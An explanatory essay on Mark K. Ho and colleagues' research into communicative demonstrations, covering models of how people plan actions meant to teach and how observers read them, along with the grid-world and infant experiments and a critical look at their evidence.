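# Mark K. Ho on communicative demonstrations: how people plan and interpret actions meant to teach

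## How does showing a task differ from doing it?

A communicative demonstration is an ordinary goal-directed action that someone performs to teach an observer something. For example, a parent showing a child how to tie a shoe still gets the shoe tied, but works slowly, exaggerates the loops, pauses, and repeats the awkward step. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021) treat these oddities as clues that help the child work out which parts of the sequence are essential and which are incidental. Children learn a good deal this way, including what tools are for and how causes lead to effects.

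It is not obvious how this can work, because hints and implications in language depend on the conventional meanings of words, and a tug on a shoelace has no conventional meaning. When a friend says they ate "some of the pizza," the listener concludes that some is left, although the sentence would also be true if the friend had eaten all of it. The listener reasons that the friend wants to be informative and would have said "all" if the pizza were gone. To reason this way, the listener must already know what "some" and "all" mean.

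Ho and colleagues argue that an action's ordinary purpose takes the place of the literal meaning it lacks. People can explain and predict behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, a capacity called theory of mind, and they apply it to nearly everything they see others do. If they see someone reach for a shoelace, they assume the person wants the shoe tied and thinks this will help. A demonstrator can foresee that default interpretation and choose movements that lead the observer to the right conclusion.

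Mark Ho, a cognitive scientist at New York University, developed the account with several collaborators. He recounts in *About Me* that he took his doctorate at Brown University, where he worked on teaching and social learning with the psychologists Joseph Austerweil and Fiery Cushman and took a master's degree in computer science with Michael Littman. All three co-authored the main papers. The series began with *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), a conference paper with a rule for choosing which path to show. *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) replaced the choice among whole paths with step-by-step planning over the observer's beliefs, and reported the series' first tests of human observers. The 2021 article builds on both papers and extends the account to demonstrations of cause and effect and to studies of infants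 and children.

### The formal tools

The account starts by describing a task formally as a Markov decision process. This lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the actor, the results of those actions, and a reward function, which is a rule for how good or bad each state or outcome is. A discount factor, a number no greater than 1, can make later rewards count for less. In Ho's experiments the task is a grid on a screen. The state is the square the player occupies, the actions are moves up, down, left and right, and reaching a goal square earns a reward. One can then calculate the value of any move, which is the total reward to expect from making it and then playing as well as possible.

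Real people do not always make the best move. A softmax rule allows for this by making better actions more probable but not certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of action / λ)

The number λ sets how randomly the actor chooses. If one move is worth 10 points and another 8, an actor with λ = 2 picks the better one about 2.7 times as often as the worse. With λ = 0.5, it picks the better one about 55 times as often. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its moves. This actor does instrumental planning, which means it chooses actions only for their effects on the physical world, so it behaves the same way with or without an audience.

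Inverse planning runs the calculation backwards. The observer sees a path and asks which goal, or which facts about the world, would make it a sensible one. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(reward function | path) ∝ P(path | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term is the observer's prior belief, which Ho and colleagues (2016) set equal for all candidates. The result is the posterior, the observer's belief after seeing the path. Computer scientists call this process inverse reinforcement learning when a machine uses it to infer a reward function.

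An observer who reasons like this while assuming that the actor is only doing the task is called a literal observer, or a "naïve observer" in the 2018 paper. The literal observer knows nothing of teaching and interprets every step as a more or less competent attempt to earn reward, which makes it the counterpart of the dictionary.

### Two sources of the idea

The step from interpreting actions to choosing them for an observer came from research on teaching by example. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) starts from the observation that a good teacher does not choose true examples at random. Anyone teaching "even numbers" could offer 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets are correct, but a beginner who sees the first will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". The paper proposes that the probability of a teacher choosing an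 example is proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the right concept, raised to a power α. At α = 0, the teacher is equally likely to choose any true example. At α = 1, the probability is directly proportional to the learner's belief, and as α grows, the teacher settles on the most convincing example.

Their test was a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a rectangle and a learner guesses where the rectangle lies. The most useful inside points are in the corners, and the most useful outside points are just over the edge. When eighteen students played the teacher, 87 per cent of their inside points fell in corner regions and 97 per cent of their outside points fell in the band nearest the boundary, after correcting for area. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked the points tended to draw rectangles with the inside points in the corners, but learners who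 had picked the points themselves did not.

The other source is pragmatics, the study of how meaning depends on context and intention. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, showed people small sets of objects and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word. Their model assumed that speakers choose words that narrow down the candidates and that listeners know this. Once they added a separate measure of how much each object stood out, the model's predictions correlated with listeners' bets at 0.99, or 0.87 excluding cases where it predicted 0 or 100.

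In a later review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank give an example with three faces, one of which is the speaker's friend. The first has a hat and glasses, the second only glasses, and the third neither. The speaker can mention the hat or the glasses and says "my friend has glasses". A literal listener splits belief evenly between the first two faces. But mentioning the hat would have identified the first face for certain, so a listener who considers the speaker's options leans towards the face with only glasses. With α = 1 and equal priors, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of that face. The inference has the same form as the pizza example, with "glasses" in place of "some" and "hat" in place of "all".

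The teacher and the speaker use the same mathematics. The speaker in this model weighs an utterance by exp(α × log of the literal listener's belief), which equals that belief raised to the power α. The models differ in how far each party anticipates the other. Shafto's teacher and learner each allow for the other until neither has reason to change, whereas Goodman and Frank end the chain of reasoning at a listener who takes words literally.

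### The 2016 rule on a small grid

Ho and colleagues carried the teacher's rule over to actions. The "example" is now a whole path, and the "concept" is the reward function that makes the path worth taking:

P(show this path | reward function) ∝ P(reward function | path)^α

The probability on the right is the literal observer's posterior. The demonstrator imagines someone who thinks they are just doing the task, works out what that person would conclude from each possible path, and favours the paths that would lead that person to the correct conclusion.

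An appendix to the 2016 paper gives a proof for a very small case, a grid three squares by two. The actor starts in the middle of one long side, and two possible goals, X and Y, occupy the far corners. The actor can reach either goal in two moves, by an inner or an outer path. The inner path goes straight ahead to the square between the goals and then turns. The outer path goes sideways first and then ahead. Since the paths are equally short, a person who only wants the reward has no reason to prefer one over the other.

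They differ in how likely someone with the other goal would be to take them. An actor who wants Y can still end up on X by mistake. On the inner path that takes one error, since the first step was a perfectly good step towards Y. On the outer path the actor has to start off in the wrong direction and then carry on. The proof uses only this inequality, together with the assumption that someone who wants X takes the outer path at least as often as the inner one. Any numbers that respect the two conditions will serve as an illustration:

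| Path | Chance if the goal is X | Chance if the goal is Y | Observer's belief in X | Chance of showing it for X, α = 1 | Chance of showing it for X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer path to X | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Inner path to X | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Inner path to Y | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Outer path to Y | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

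The observer's belief is 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.05), or 0.90, after the inner path to X and 0.47 / (0.47 + 0.01), or 0.98, after the outer path. The demonstrator prefers the outer path by only 1.08 to 1 when α = 1, but by about 5 to 1 when α = 20. The direction of the effect follows from the proof, but its size depends heavily on α, which the theory does not fix in advance.

The result also depends on the literal observer believing that actors sometimes make mistakes. An observer who believed they never did would assume that nobody who wanted Y would end up at X. Either path to X would then prove the goal, and the demonstrator would have no reason to take the clearer one.

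A stranger prediction is that demonstrators may repeat an informative move. When extra steps carry almost no penalty, they can make the move, step back in a way that doesn't mislead the observer, and make it again. Ho and colleagues call this looping. A parent does something similar when redoing the same loop of a shoelace for a child. Looping would waste effort if the person only wanted to reach the goal.

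### What people did

In the first of the paper's two experiments, Ho and colleagues had 60 people recruited online move around a grid with three possible goals, marked %, # and &. They excluded one person for missing data. In a practice block, everyone first had to find the reward themselves. After that, all participants knew where it was. Those in the Do condition earned a bonus for reaching the reward, while those in the Show condition earned one based on how well a randomly matched partner did, who would see their moves but not know the location. Each person played nine rounds, three for each goal.

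For two of the goals, % and &, approaching from one side reveals the player's goal more clearly, according to the model. A player heading for & could go right and then up, but many of those steps would also fit a player heading for #. Going up first and then right removes much of the doubt about the goal. In three rounds per goal, Show participants approached from the more informative side 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for Do participants. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments.

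So the instruction to show changed how people moved, in the direction the model predicts. It is less clear how strongly the Show group favoured the telling side. Someone choosing a side at random would use the telling side about 1.5 times in three, and the Show average is less than two standard errors above that. Part of the gap between the groups comes from the Do group, who used the telling side in only about a third of rounds. Path length cannot explain why they used it so rarely, because the two routes are equally long.

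For the third goal, #, the model predicts no difference between the conditions, but Show participants more often took a swerving path with more than one change of direction (0.83 times in three rounds, against 0.26 in the Do condition). Ho and colleagues noticed this pattern in the plotted paths and tested it afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. They suggest that people zigzagged to approximate a straight diagonal and so show that they were heading directly for the goal. If so, people were communicating in a way that the model does not capture, perhaps because they expected their partner to notice the overall direction of travel, whereas the model's literal observer treats each move separately.

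### Early objections

The six published NIPS reviews of the draft of *Showing versus Doing* (2016) raise several doubts about how much the experiment proves. One reviewer complained that the predictions were stated only in words and asked whether they could be derived from the model. The final paper derives them for one small grid in its two-goal proof. Another reviewer thought the statistics were unsuitable, asked for a single analysis of condition and goal together, and was not sure it would find any effect. The final paper reports such an analysis for % and &, and its clearest result is the effect of condition.

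Two reviewers objected that the figure comparing people with the model shows only the model's two most probable paths for each goal. The published figure still does. One reviewer guessed that a planner indifferent among equally short routes would zigzag fairly often, which a figure with two L-shaped paths hides. The data give this guess some support, since people in the Do condition hardly ever swerved. They seem to have preferred straight runs, a preference that the model of plain doing leaves out.

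A demonstrator's path ends on the goal, and the partner can see where it stopped, so it is not obvious why the demonstrator would also choose a route that disambiguates the goal. In the model, the demonstrator does this because the observer allows for mistakes. People may instead have wanted the partner to catch on early. On the small grid, a sideways first step already points to X, while a step straight ahead leaves the goal unclear, so this motive would also lead them to take the outer path. The experiment cannot separate the two motives, and it did not measure whether partners learned more from the disambiguating paths.

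The reviewer also worried that people told to show in the paper's second experiment might just behave more erratically, which could be mistaken for teaching. Demonstrators in that experiment had to convey which colours of tile were safe to step on. That task suits the question better because the observer cannot tell the answer from the final square.

The 2016 rule scores a path only by what the observer will believe at the end of it, so two equally convincing paths count as equally good even if the demonstrator loses points on one of them. But a parent tying a shoe before school has to teach the knot and still get out of the door. Ho and colleagues gave this as one reason for rebuilding the model in 2018 so that the demonstrator weighs the rewards of the task against the value of being understood.

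## How does a demonstrator decide what to show?

The rebuilt model combines the task and the observer's belief in a single score and computes it one move at a time. The 2016 rule ranked complete paths from a finite list, so Ho and colleagues had to limit path length, and they assumed that the result of every move was certain. A step-by-step planner doesn't need such a list and can respond to what has just happened, which matters when a move can fail, as when a lace slips out of the parent's fingers halfway through the knot.

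### Adding belief to the value of a move

In the supplement to the 2021 article, Ho and colleagues define the value of a move like this:

Q(a, s, b) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ G(s, a, s′) + β × (b′(w) − b(w)) + γ × max Q(a′, s′, b′) ]

Q is the value of making move a from square s while the observer holds belief b. The sum covers every square s′ where the move might end, each weighted by the probability of ending there. G is the reward or penalty from the task itself, such as the points for reaching a goal.

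Here w is the true state of the world, for example that orange tiles are safe. The observer assigns w probability b(w) before the move and b′(w) after it, and the weight β converts the change into points. With β = 10, raising that probability from 0 to 1 is worth ten points. The last term is the value of acting optimally from the new square and the new belief, multiplied by the discount factor γ.

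The new belief comes from the literal observer, who updates after every move:

b′(w) ∝ P(a | s, w) × P(s′ | s, a, w) × b(w)

The first factor is the probability that someone who was only doing the task would choose this move if w were true. The second is the probability that the move would turn out as it did. The observer therefore learns from both what the actor tries and what happens next.

If β is zero, the belief term disappears and the equation describes instrumental planning. The belief term can also take other forms. For example, someone who wants to hide what they know would count a rise in the observer's belief as a loss, and would choose actions that keep the observer from learning it.

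The model rewards changes in the observer's belief, so before discounting, the gains and losses along a path add up to the final belief minus the initial one. A demonstrator therefore cannot earn extra reward by confusing the observer and then correcting the confusion. Discounting makes early gains count slightly more, so this demonstrator has a reason to be clear early on, unlike one following the 2016 rule.

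The equation assumes that the demonstrator knows exactly what the observer believes and how each move will change those beliefs. Ho and colleagues conceded in 2018 that this is rarely true in real life, and that a demonstrator's uncertainty about the observer's state of mind could affect demonstrations in ways the model cannot explain.

### A choice between two tiles

Suppose an orange tile and a white tile lead to the goal equally fast. White is always safe. Stepping on orange loses 2 points if orange is dangerous and none if it is safe. Orange is in fact safe, but the observer starts out thinking it is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

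For their simulations of tasks like this, Ho and colleagues set β at 10 and γ at 0.95. They also added occasional random moves to the softmax rule. With probability ε = 0.05 the actor picks any available move at random, and otherwise follows the softmax rule with its randomness, which they write as 1/α, set at 0.05. (This 1/α does the job of λ in the earlier formula, and α here is not the exponent of the 2016 rule.) If the two tiles are the only options, the numbers come out as follows:

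| | Step on orange | Step on white |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a doer takes it if orange is safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that a doer takes it if orange is dangerous | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Observer's belief that orange is safe, afterwards | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Belief reward at β = 10 | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Chance that a demonstrator takes it | 0.975 | 0.025 |

Someone who is just doing the task has no reason to prefer either tile. For the demonstrator, orange is worth about 6 points more than white, so they step on white only when a random move takes them there. Stepping on white would be slightly misleading, because people who know orange is dangerous nearly always choose white.

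A demonstrator will also take a detour to reach a choice like this. A two-step detour loses less than one point of discounted reward, and stepping on orange at the end of it still gains more than four.

The result changes if the orange tile lies on a longer route. The simulated observer expects people to take the shortest safe route except when they move at random, and a random move is equally likely whether orange is safe or not. A step on orange then leaves the observer's belief at 0.50, so the demonstrator's detour teaches the observer nothing about whether orange is safe.

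An observer who expects people to be less efficient would learn more. Ho and colleagues later fitted settings to their Show participants, which averaged 1.64 for randomness, 0.09 for the random-move rate and 0.93 for the discount factor. An observer with these average settings would raise their belief to about 0.68 after seeing the actor take four steps by way of orange when two would have done. Whether an action is worth showing therefore depends on how competent the demonstrator thinks the observer expects people to be.

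### Coloured tiles

In Experiment 1a, 58 people faced this kind of choice, 29 in each condition. They moved a circle around a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward structures. Everyone first practised on all eight, learning by trial and error which colours were safe and then using that knowledge on a new grid.

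In the main part, both groups knew which colours were safe. The Show group was also told that a partner would watch their moves without seeing their points, then play on a different grid. The partner's winnings would be added to each participant's own bonus. The grid had to be different because, on the same grid, the best way to teach would have been to do the task efficiently and let the partner copy it.

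As the model predicted, Show participants' paths included a higher proportion of coloured tiles and a more even mix of colours. In an earlier report of the coloured-tile task by Ho and colleagues, people who were showing revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were just doing the task. The 2016 model had predicted this looping.

Ho and colleagues then fitted two models to each person's moves, one with only instrumental planning and one with belief-directed planning. The second model includes the first as a special case, so it can never fit worse. They therefore tested whether it fit better than expected by chance, given its extra adjustable parameters. It did not for the Do group (χ²(87) = 100.78, p = .15), but it did by a wide margin for the Show group (χ²(87) = 391.60, p < 10⁻³⁹).

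This partly answers the 2016 reviewer's worry about erratic behaviour, because the instrumental model allowed each person's actions to be as random as the data required and still did worse for the Show group. The weight on the observer's belief, β, averaged 5.31 (standard error 1.35) in the Show group and 2.55 (standard error 0.74) in the Do group. The difference is statistically significant but not large relative to those standard errors.

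Experiment 1a in the 2021 article is almost certainly a reanalysis of the second experiment in the 2016 paper. Both report 60 recruits, two exclusions for missing data, the same eight reward structures, the same practice rounds and the same bonus of two cents a point. The difference between the groups in the variety of colours visited was 0.11 in 2016 and 0.16 in 2021, and these figures match if the first calculation used natural logarithms and the second used base 2. The 2018 paper also presents its new model as capturing further aspects of the 2016 data. The 2021 article therefore improves the model of this behaviour but does not replicate the finding, and the evidence from coloured tiles still comes from one sample of 58 people.

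The task also does little to test the new model's trade-off between reward and belief. There was no penalty for taking extra steps or stepping on a safe colour. In the 2016 analysis the two groups won about the same number of points, so people could show as much as they liked without losing points.

### Jumper tiles

In Experiment 2a, showing could mean losing points. Ho and colleagues recruited 80 people, 41 for the Show condition and 39 for the Do condition. Participants earned 50 points for reaching the goal, lost 1 for each step, and lost 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry the player over the next tile. Strong jumpers moved the player two tiles three-quarters of the time and one tile otherwise, and weak jumpers had the reverse odds. All participants knew which kind they had. Those in the Show condition also won 50 points if a partner who watched them could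 tell whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and lost 50 if the partner could not.

A demonstrator can convey that jumpers are strong in two ways. One is to use them repeatedly and let the partner count the successes. Each double jump triples the odds in favour of "strong", whatever colour of tile the player passes over. The other is to jump where failure would lose points. When a red tile comes next, a player who jumps loses 2.5 points on average if the jumpers are strong and 7.5 if they are weak. Someone who takes that risk evidently expects to clear the tile, and an observer who thinks about intentions can conclude this before seeing where the player lands.

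Ho and colleagues used this difference to test what demonstrators assume about their observers. They simulated one demonstrator planning for the full literal observer and another planning for a reduced observer who learns only from the results of jumps (the second factor in the updating formula). Both demonstrators jumped more than someone just doing the task. Only the one planning for the full observer took more risky jumps, because the reduced observer learns no more from a risky jump than from a safe one.

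People in the Show condition made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people in the Do condition. Their jumps were also more likely to be risky, with odds about 2.7 times as high. This second difference is in the share of jumps that were risky, so more jumping alone does not explain it.

This is the best evidence in the article that people plan for an observer who infers intentions, because demonstrators accepted a real chance of losing points to be understood. It is not conclusive, since a leap over a red tile is also more eye-catching than a leap over a white one, and a demonstrator might choose it for that reason without considering what it implies about their beliefs.

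The model comparison was less clear-cut this time. Belief-directed planning fitted the Show group far better than instrumental planning did (χ²(123) = 1328.24), but it also fitted the Do group better (χ²(117) = 174.27, p < .0001), even though those participants had not been asked to communicate anything.

The Do result may be an artefact of how the article counts parameters. The main text counts three extra parameters per person, but the supplement counts four, which matches its list of seven for the full model and three for the plain one. With four, chance would produce a Do result this large about 15 per cent of the time. The Show results in both experiments are very strong with either number.

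Comparing the two groups directly avoids the problem. Ho and colleagues shuffled people between the conditions 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference between the groups in how much the fit improved that was as large as the real one. The same was true of Experiment 1a. The average β was 5.68 in the Show group and 1.49 in the Do group, so the groups differed more clearly than with coloured tiles.

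In the fitted models, the average rate of random moves was 0.18 in the Show group and 0.03 in the Do group. Even the richer model evidently left many of the demonstrators' moves unexplained. Some of these may have been attempts to communicate in ways the model does not cover, like the zigzag paths in the 2016 experiment.

### Planning or rules of thumb?

Ho and colleagues describe the problem a demonstrator solves but take no position on the mental steps involved. Those steps could be demanding, because a planner has to consider each square with each belief the observer might hold there. In the coloured-tile task, a belief is a set of eight probabilities. Even for the computer simulations, the researchers had to replace the continuous range of beliefs with a limited number of sample points.

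People might also visit more colours, with much less planning, by following a simple rule like "step on every safe colour". Ho and colleagues did not fit such a rule to the coloured-tile data, so their comparison shows that belief-directed planning fits better than plain planning, but not that it fits better than this rule would. In Experiment 1a, the belief-directed model improved the fit for Show participants by an average of 13.5, with a standard deviation of 8.8, so it helped a good deal with some people and hardly at all with others.

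Ho later co-authored *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (Harootonian, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), which directly tested planning against rules of thumb, though in a different kind of teaching. The study compared teachers who reason about what a learner knows, which it calls mentalizing, with teachers who rely on simple cues. *Nature Human Behaviour* accepted the paper in July 2026, according to co-author Yael Niv's group at Princeton (Niv Lab, 2026).

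In the task described in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a learner travels down a network of points, each worth some reward, but knows only some of the connections. The teacher knows all the connections, sees the route the learner took, and may reveal one connection. The aim is to choose the one that will most improve the learner's next route.

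A small invented network shows how the two strategies can differ. The start leads to A, worth 5 points, and B, worth 1. A leads to C, worth 6, and D, worth 4, while B leads only to D. The learner goes to B and then D for 5 points, although going to A and then C would have earned 11.

A teacher using a reward rule adds up the rewards at the two ends of each connection and reveals the one with the highest total, which is A to C. But a learner who knew how to reach A would probably have gone there instead of to D. Five states of knowledge would make the route to D sensible, and in four of them the learner doesn't know the connection from the start to A. If the learner was equally likely to know or not know each connection, revealing the one from the start to A gains 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the one from A to C.

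In the first experiment, people's teaching scores fell into two clusters, which the average did not show. Some participants chose as if they were working out what the learner did not know, and others as if they were following the rewards.

Two preregistered experiments showed that a person's strategy can change. People who practised on networks where the reward rule happened to give the right answer came to rely on it more, and then did worse on networks where it was misleading. Participants taught better when they first marked three connections they thought the learner might not know, and the benefit lasted into later rounds without this step. Many of the people who used the rule could evidently reason about the learner but did not do so unprompted.

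Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that teachers keep track of what learners believe. In *Teachers recruit mentalizing regions to represent learners’ beliefs*, Vélez, Chen and colleagues scanned 28 people as they chose examples to teach learners how to answer abstract multiple-choice questions, and found that brain regions involved in thinking about other minds represented the learners' beliefs.

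Neither task is a communicative demonstration, because a teacher who reveals a connection or picks an example does not also have to complete a task of their own or anticipate how an observer will interpret each move. Demonstrating seems harder, which makes shortcuts more tempting, but people have far more practice at showing things with their hands than at revealing connections in a network.

The coloured-tile task could help separate the two explanations if the safe orange tile lay on a longer route. Someone following the rule "step on every safe colour" would take the detour no matter who was watching. A belief-directed planner would take the detour if the observer expected people to wander a little, but not if the observer expected people to be efficient and would attribute the detour to chance.

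## How does an observer read a demonstration?

An observer who knows that an action is meant for them can ask why the actor chose to do it this way. When a parent folds a shoelace into "bunny ears", a literal observer can only suppose that the folds help to tie the shoe. A child who knows that this is a lesson can also see the folds as an aid to learning. Ho and colleagues call this second kind of observer pragmatic: they assume that the actor is trying to inform a literal observer, and infer which facts would have led such an actor to make these moves.

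The calculation uses Bayes' rule again, one move at a time:

b′ₚ(w) ∝ P(a | s, b, w, showing) × P(s′ | s, a, w) × bₚ(w)

Here bₚ(w) is the pragmatic observer's belief that w is the true state of the world. The second factor, the chance that the move would turn out as it did, is the same as for the literal observer. The first factor is now the probability that a belief-directed planner would choose the move if w were true. That planner's choice depends on b, the literal observer's beliefs at that point, so the pragmatic observer must track an imagined literal observer's beliefs as well as their own.

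Demonstrators could in turn plan for pragmatic observers, observers could take that into account, and so on. Ho and colleagues mostly stop here, because going beyond the first few levels usually adds little predictive power to models of this kind.

### The orange tile again

In the earlier choice between an orange and a white tile, a demonstrator who knows that orange is safe steps on it with probability 0.975. One who knows that it is dangerous steps on white with the same probability, because orange would both lose points and mislead the observer. The two kinds of observer then reach these conclusions:

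| Belief that orange is safe | After a step on orange | After a step on white |
|---|---|---|
| Literal observer | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Pragmatic observer | 0.975 | 0.025 |

The literal and pragmatic observers differ little after a step on orange, but a great deal after a step on white. The literal observer treats a step on white as only weak evidence that orange is dangerous, while the pragmatic observer treats it as nearly conclusive, because a demonstrator who knew that orange was safe would have taken the chance to show it. Most of what the pragmatic observer gains over the literal one comes from what the demonstrator chose not to do, just as the listener in the pizza example learns from the absence of the word "all".

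Ho and colleagues identify two effects of reading an action this way. The first, "inferential amplification", strengthens inferences that a literal observer would also draw, because the demonstrator evidently wanted the observer to draw them. The second, "deviation attribution", lets the observer explain actions that would otherwise look like mistakes, such as the bunny ears.

### Adults watching adults

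In Experiment 1b, which Ho and colleagues first reported in 2018, new participants each watched an animation of one of the 464 paths that people had taken over coloured tiles in Experiment 1a, and judged which colours were safe. The researchers also told half of them that their partner knew they were watching and was trying to show them which colours were safe. Two people were assigned to each combination of path and instruction, for a total of 1,856 observers if every place was filled.

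Paths from the Show group raised the odds of a correct judgment by a factor of about 1.5 compared with paths from the Do group, and the instruction raised them by a factor of about 1.14. Accuracy rises less than the odds do. If observers would otherwise get 80 per cent of their judgments right, the Show group's paths would bring them to about 86 per cent and the instruction to about 82.

Showing worked, but the evidence that observers read the paths pragmatically is much weaker. The instruction's effect on accuracy was barely statistically significant (p is about .04), and Ho and colleagues found no sign that the instruction helped more with Show paths than with Do paths. The instruction also raised confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. People may watch more closely when they think someone is trying to teach them, which could produce the same results.

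In Experiment 2b, which used the jumper tiles, 320 people each watched one demonstrator through 16 rounds, replaying the videos as often as they liked, and judged whether the jumpers in each round were strong or weak. Demonstrations from the Show group again helped, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 (the article gives 2.31, which does not match its coefficient of 0.90). Telling observers that their partner was trying to show them the answer made no detectable difference (p = .90), and neither the instruction nor the type of demonstration affected confidence.

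Ho and colleagues suggest that the instruction could make little difference because observers had only two possibilities to choose between, compared with eight sets of safe colours in Experiment 1b, and the Show demonstrations were already much more informative than the Do ones. Another likely reason is that the result of a jump is easy to see, so observers could count the double jumps without thinking about anyone's intentions.

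The comparison groups in both experiments heard nothing about their partner's intentions, rather than hearing that the partner was only doing the task. Some observers may therefore have guessed from the loops and risky jumps that they were watching a lesson. If so, they were also interpreting the actions pragmatically, and being told that the partner was teaching would have added little.

A simpler task gives better evidence that adults interpret actions in this way. Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, showed adults a cartoon animal standing between two tables. One table held a single unfamiliar object, and the other held an identical object and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two objects, and participants had to pick the one it wanted. If it had wanted the object that was on both tables, it could have shown this by turning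 to the other table, so it probably wanted the different one. Participants chose that object 81 per cent of the time when the animal only looked, and about as often when it also pointed or spoke.

Participants' choices depended on what the animal knew and intended. When a barrier hid the single object from the animal, participants chose at chance level (51 per cent). They also chose at chance level (53 per cent) when a tornado turned the animal round and dropped it facing the table with two objects, compared with 80 per cent when it had turned by itself. When the animal turned in response to a greeting or a bell, choices moved towards chance, but the differences were too uncertain to rely on.

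The animal was not performing a task of its own, so the study is better evidence that people interpret actions in general pragmatically than that they interpret communicative demonstrations this way. Participants also read that the animal wanted a toy, so they did not have to infer that it was making a request.

### Three studies with children

Ho and colleagues found clearer effects of communicative context in published research with infants and children. They modelled three studies in which an experimenter performed an action with or without signs that it was meant for the child. They knew the results when they built the models, and tried to match the pattern of differences between conditions, not the size of those differences.

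Butler and Markman (2012) studied how three- and four-year-olds learn that a new kind of object is magnetic. While tidying a table, an experimenter touched a wooden block called a "blicket" to some paperclips, which stuck to it. Some children saw him drop the block on the clips and exclaim "Oops!" Others saw him place it there on purpose without engaging the children, and a third group saw him do the same after saying "Look, watch this." The children then played with blickets that were not magnetic. Four-year-olds in the third group explored the blickets more and tried more often to pick up clips than those in the other two groups, which did not detectably differ. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

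In the model, the child knows that the experimenter wants to put the block away, and starts out thinking that blickets are probably not magnetic. Seeing the clips stick is some evidence that they are. But placing the block on the clips does not help put it away, so a literal observer treats the move as a mistake and learns no more from it than from an accident. A pragmatic observer can explain the move, because an experimenter who knew that blickets were magnetic might have made it to show this. If such an experimenter were three times as likely to make the move as one who knew that blickets were not magnetic, the move would triple the child's odds that they are, on top of whatever the sticking contributed.

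The model treats the accidental and deliberate versions alike because it allows the experimenter only one practical goal. A child who thought the experimenter might be using the block to gather the clips would learn more from a deliberate placement than from an accidental one. The model also does not explain the difference between three- and four-year-olds.

Hernik and Csibra (2015) tested whether infants learn what a new tool does. In the first videos, an unpeeled banana placed briefly under a blue flowerpot came out peeled, and a peeled banana placed under a pink one came out unpeeled. Later videos showed each tool in use but hid whether the banana was peeled beforehand. Infants looked longer when the banana came out in the wrong state for that tool, which suggests that it surprised them. This difference lasted across the test trials if the demonstrator had addressed the infants in the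 first videos, but otherwise appeared only in the first set of trials. When the demonstrator had addressed them but the tools had left the bananas unchanged, the researchers found no difference.

The model measures surprise by how improbable the observer thought an outcome was. After seeing one banana peeled, a pragmatic observer is more confident than a literal one that the tool is a banana peeler, and so is more surprised if a banana stays unpeeled. If the tool does nothing, the observer has no inference to strengthen. The simulation matches the order of the results, but it covers only one training trial and does not show surprise fading over repeated tests. Ho and colleagues attribute the fading to a weak belief that contrary evidence easily changes.

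### Switching on a light with the head

The study by Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) is the hardest of the three to explain by attention alone. Infants watched an experimenter bend down and switch on a light with their head. Some experimenters clutched a blanket around themselves, while others wore the blanket but had their hands free on the table. In the communicative version, the experimenter first looked at the infant and called them by name. In the other version, the experimenter waited for a colleague to signal that the infant was paying attention, and did not interact with the infant.

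After the communicative demonstration, infants copied the head action more often if the experimenter's hands had been free than if they had been busy. The researchers found no such difference when the demonstration was not communicative.

The model includes three possibilities: the experimenter has no goal, wants the light on and favours using a hand, or wants it on and favours using the head. An experimenter who uses their head when their hands are free is acting oddly. A literal observer attributes this mostly to a poor choice of action and becomes only slightly more likely to think that the head matters. A pragmatic observer infers that the experimenter used their head to show that it matters.

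When the experimenter's hands are occupied, the head is the only option, so using it shows only that the experimenter wants the light on. A pragmatic observer becomes surer of this goal and, having free hands, tends to use them. The communicative context therefore makes copying the head action more likely when the experimenter's hands are free and less likely when they are occupied. If calling the infant's name had merely increased attention, one would expect more copying in both cases.

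Another possible explanation is that the action is physically easier to imitate after the hands-free version, because hands resting on the table give an infant a posture to copy and something to lean on while bending forward. This could contribute to the result, but it does not by itself explain why communication mattered, since the same advantage should appear when the experimenter does not address the infant.

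Alternatively, infants may copy odd actions for social reasons. Bifocal stance theory separates instrumental actions, which serve material goals, from ritual-like actions, which serve social goals such as affiliation. On this view, an infant might use their head to be like the experimenter without thinking the head matters. The commentary *If you presume relevance you don't need a bifocal lens* rejects this strict division and argues that one learning mechanism, guided by relevance and communication, can produce both faithful imitation and innovation.

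Ho and colleagues' model also uses one kind of inference to explain why infants copy the head action in one case and find their own method in another. But counting how many infants copy the head action cannot settle the dispute, because they would do so whether they thought the head mattered or wanted to be like the experimenter.

### Natural pedagogy

Csibra and Gergely, who worked on these infant studies, also developed the theory of natural pedagogy, which holds that children take communicative demonstrations to convey relevant, general knowledge. A child who hears "Look, watch this" expects to learn something about blickets, not just about the block on the table.

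Ho and colleagues suggest that this expectation would be sensible because adults have a great deal of useful general knowledge that children lack, so an adult who starts communicating with a child probably means to pass some of it on. In their model, this is a prior belief about what the demonstrator wants to convey. Different priors suit other settings. For example, someone who asks a very technical question at a department seminar may mainly be demonstrating their intellect.

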